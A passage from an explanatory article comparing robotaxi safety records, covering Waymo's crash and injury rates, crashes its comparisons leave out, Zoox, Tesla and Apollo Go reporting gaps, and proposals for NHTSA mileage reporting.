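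Many Waymo cars drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Nearly half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty Waymo, and 81 percent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was on board. This explains part of the reduction in injuries. It can't explain the similar reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

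A driverless car can also contribute to a crash without being hit. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US Route 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison with human drivers because police records don't include vehicles that were never touched. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it can hide harm if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

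Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose slightly, from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. (The article calls this a 2.6 percent increase, but it is 0.4 percent.) Waymo drove about 37 million miles in the Bay Area in 2025. If all those miles had replaced human driving within the city, Waymo's own rates imply roughly 150 fewer police-reported injury crashes, or about 5 percent of the city's injuries if each crash hurt one person. Other changes in traffic could easily hide an effect of that size, and the effect would be smaller if robotaxis added to the total amount of driving. City totals are therefore a weak test of Waymo's safety for now, but will become a better one as the fleet grows.

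Crash rates also leave out violations that happen to harm nobody. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, but these violations would have entered the crash record only if a car had hit a child. The record doesn't include cases where a car blocks an ambulance either. A regulator therefore needs to count these events separately, even for a fleet with an excellent crash record.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

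Similar calculations are impossible for other American companies, because they must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage. Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some of them with a safety driver on board. Its injury rate would be worse than Waymo's human benchmark if its cars drove a million miles in that time, but slightly better than Waymo's own rate if they drove 10 million.

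Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts almost all the important details, including the description of what happened. Futurism's *Wreck Less* counts three reported crashes in about 7,000 miles during Tesla's first month of robotaxi service in Austin. That is a poor start, but 7,000 miles driven in 2025, with an employee in each car, is little evidence about the service now.

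Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. That may be far enough to measure an injury rate, but China's government doesn't publish crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts about crashes. A failure in Wuhan in April 2026 was too large to hide because Apollo Go's cars stopped across the city, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed.

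In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the American system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports from every company, by month and location, with driverless miles separated from supervised ones. They also recommend using the same injury scale as the police and stopping companies from redacting entire crash descriptions. With those changes, researchers could calculate each company's crash rate soon after the reports came in, without reading hundreds of descriptions by hand.
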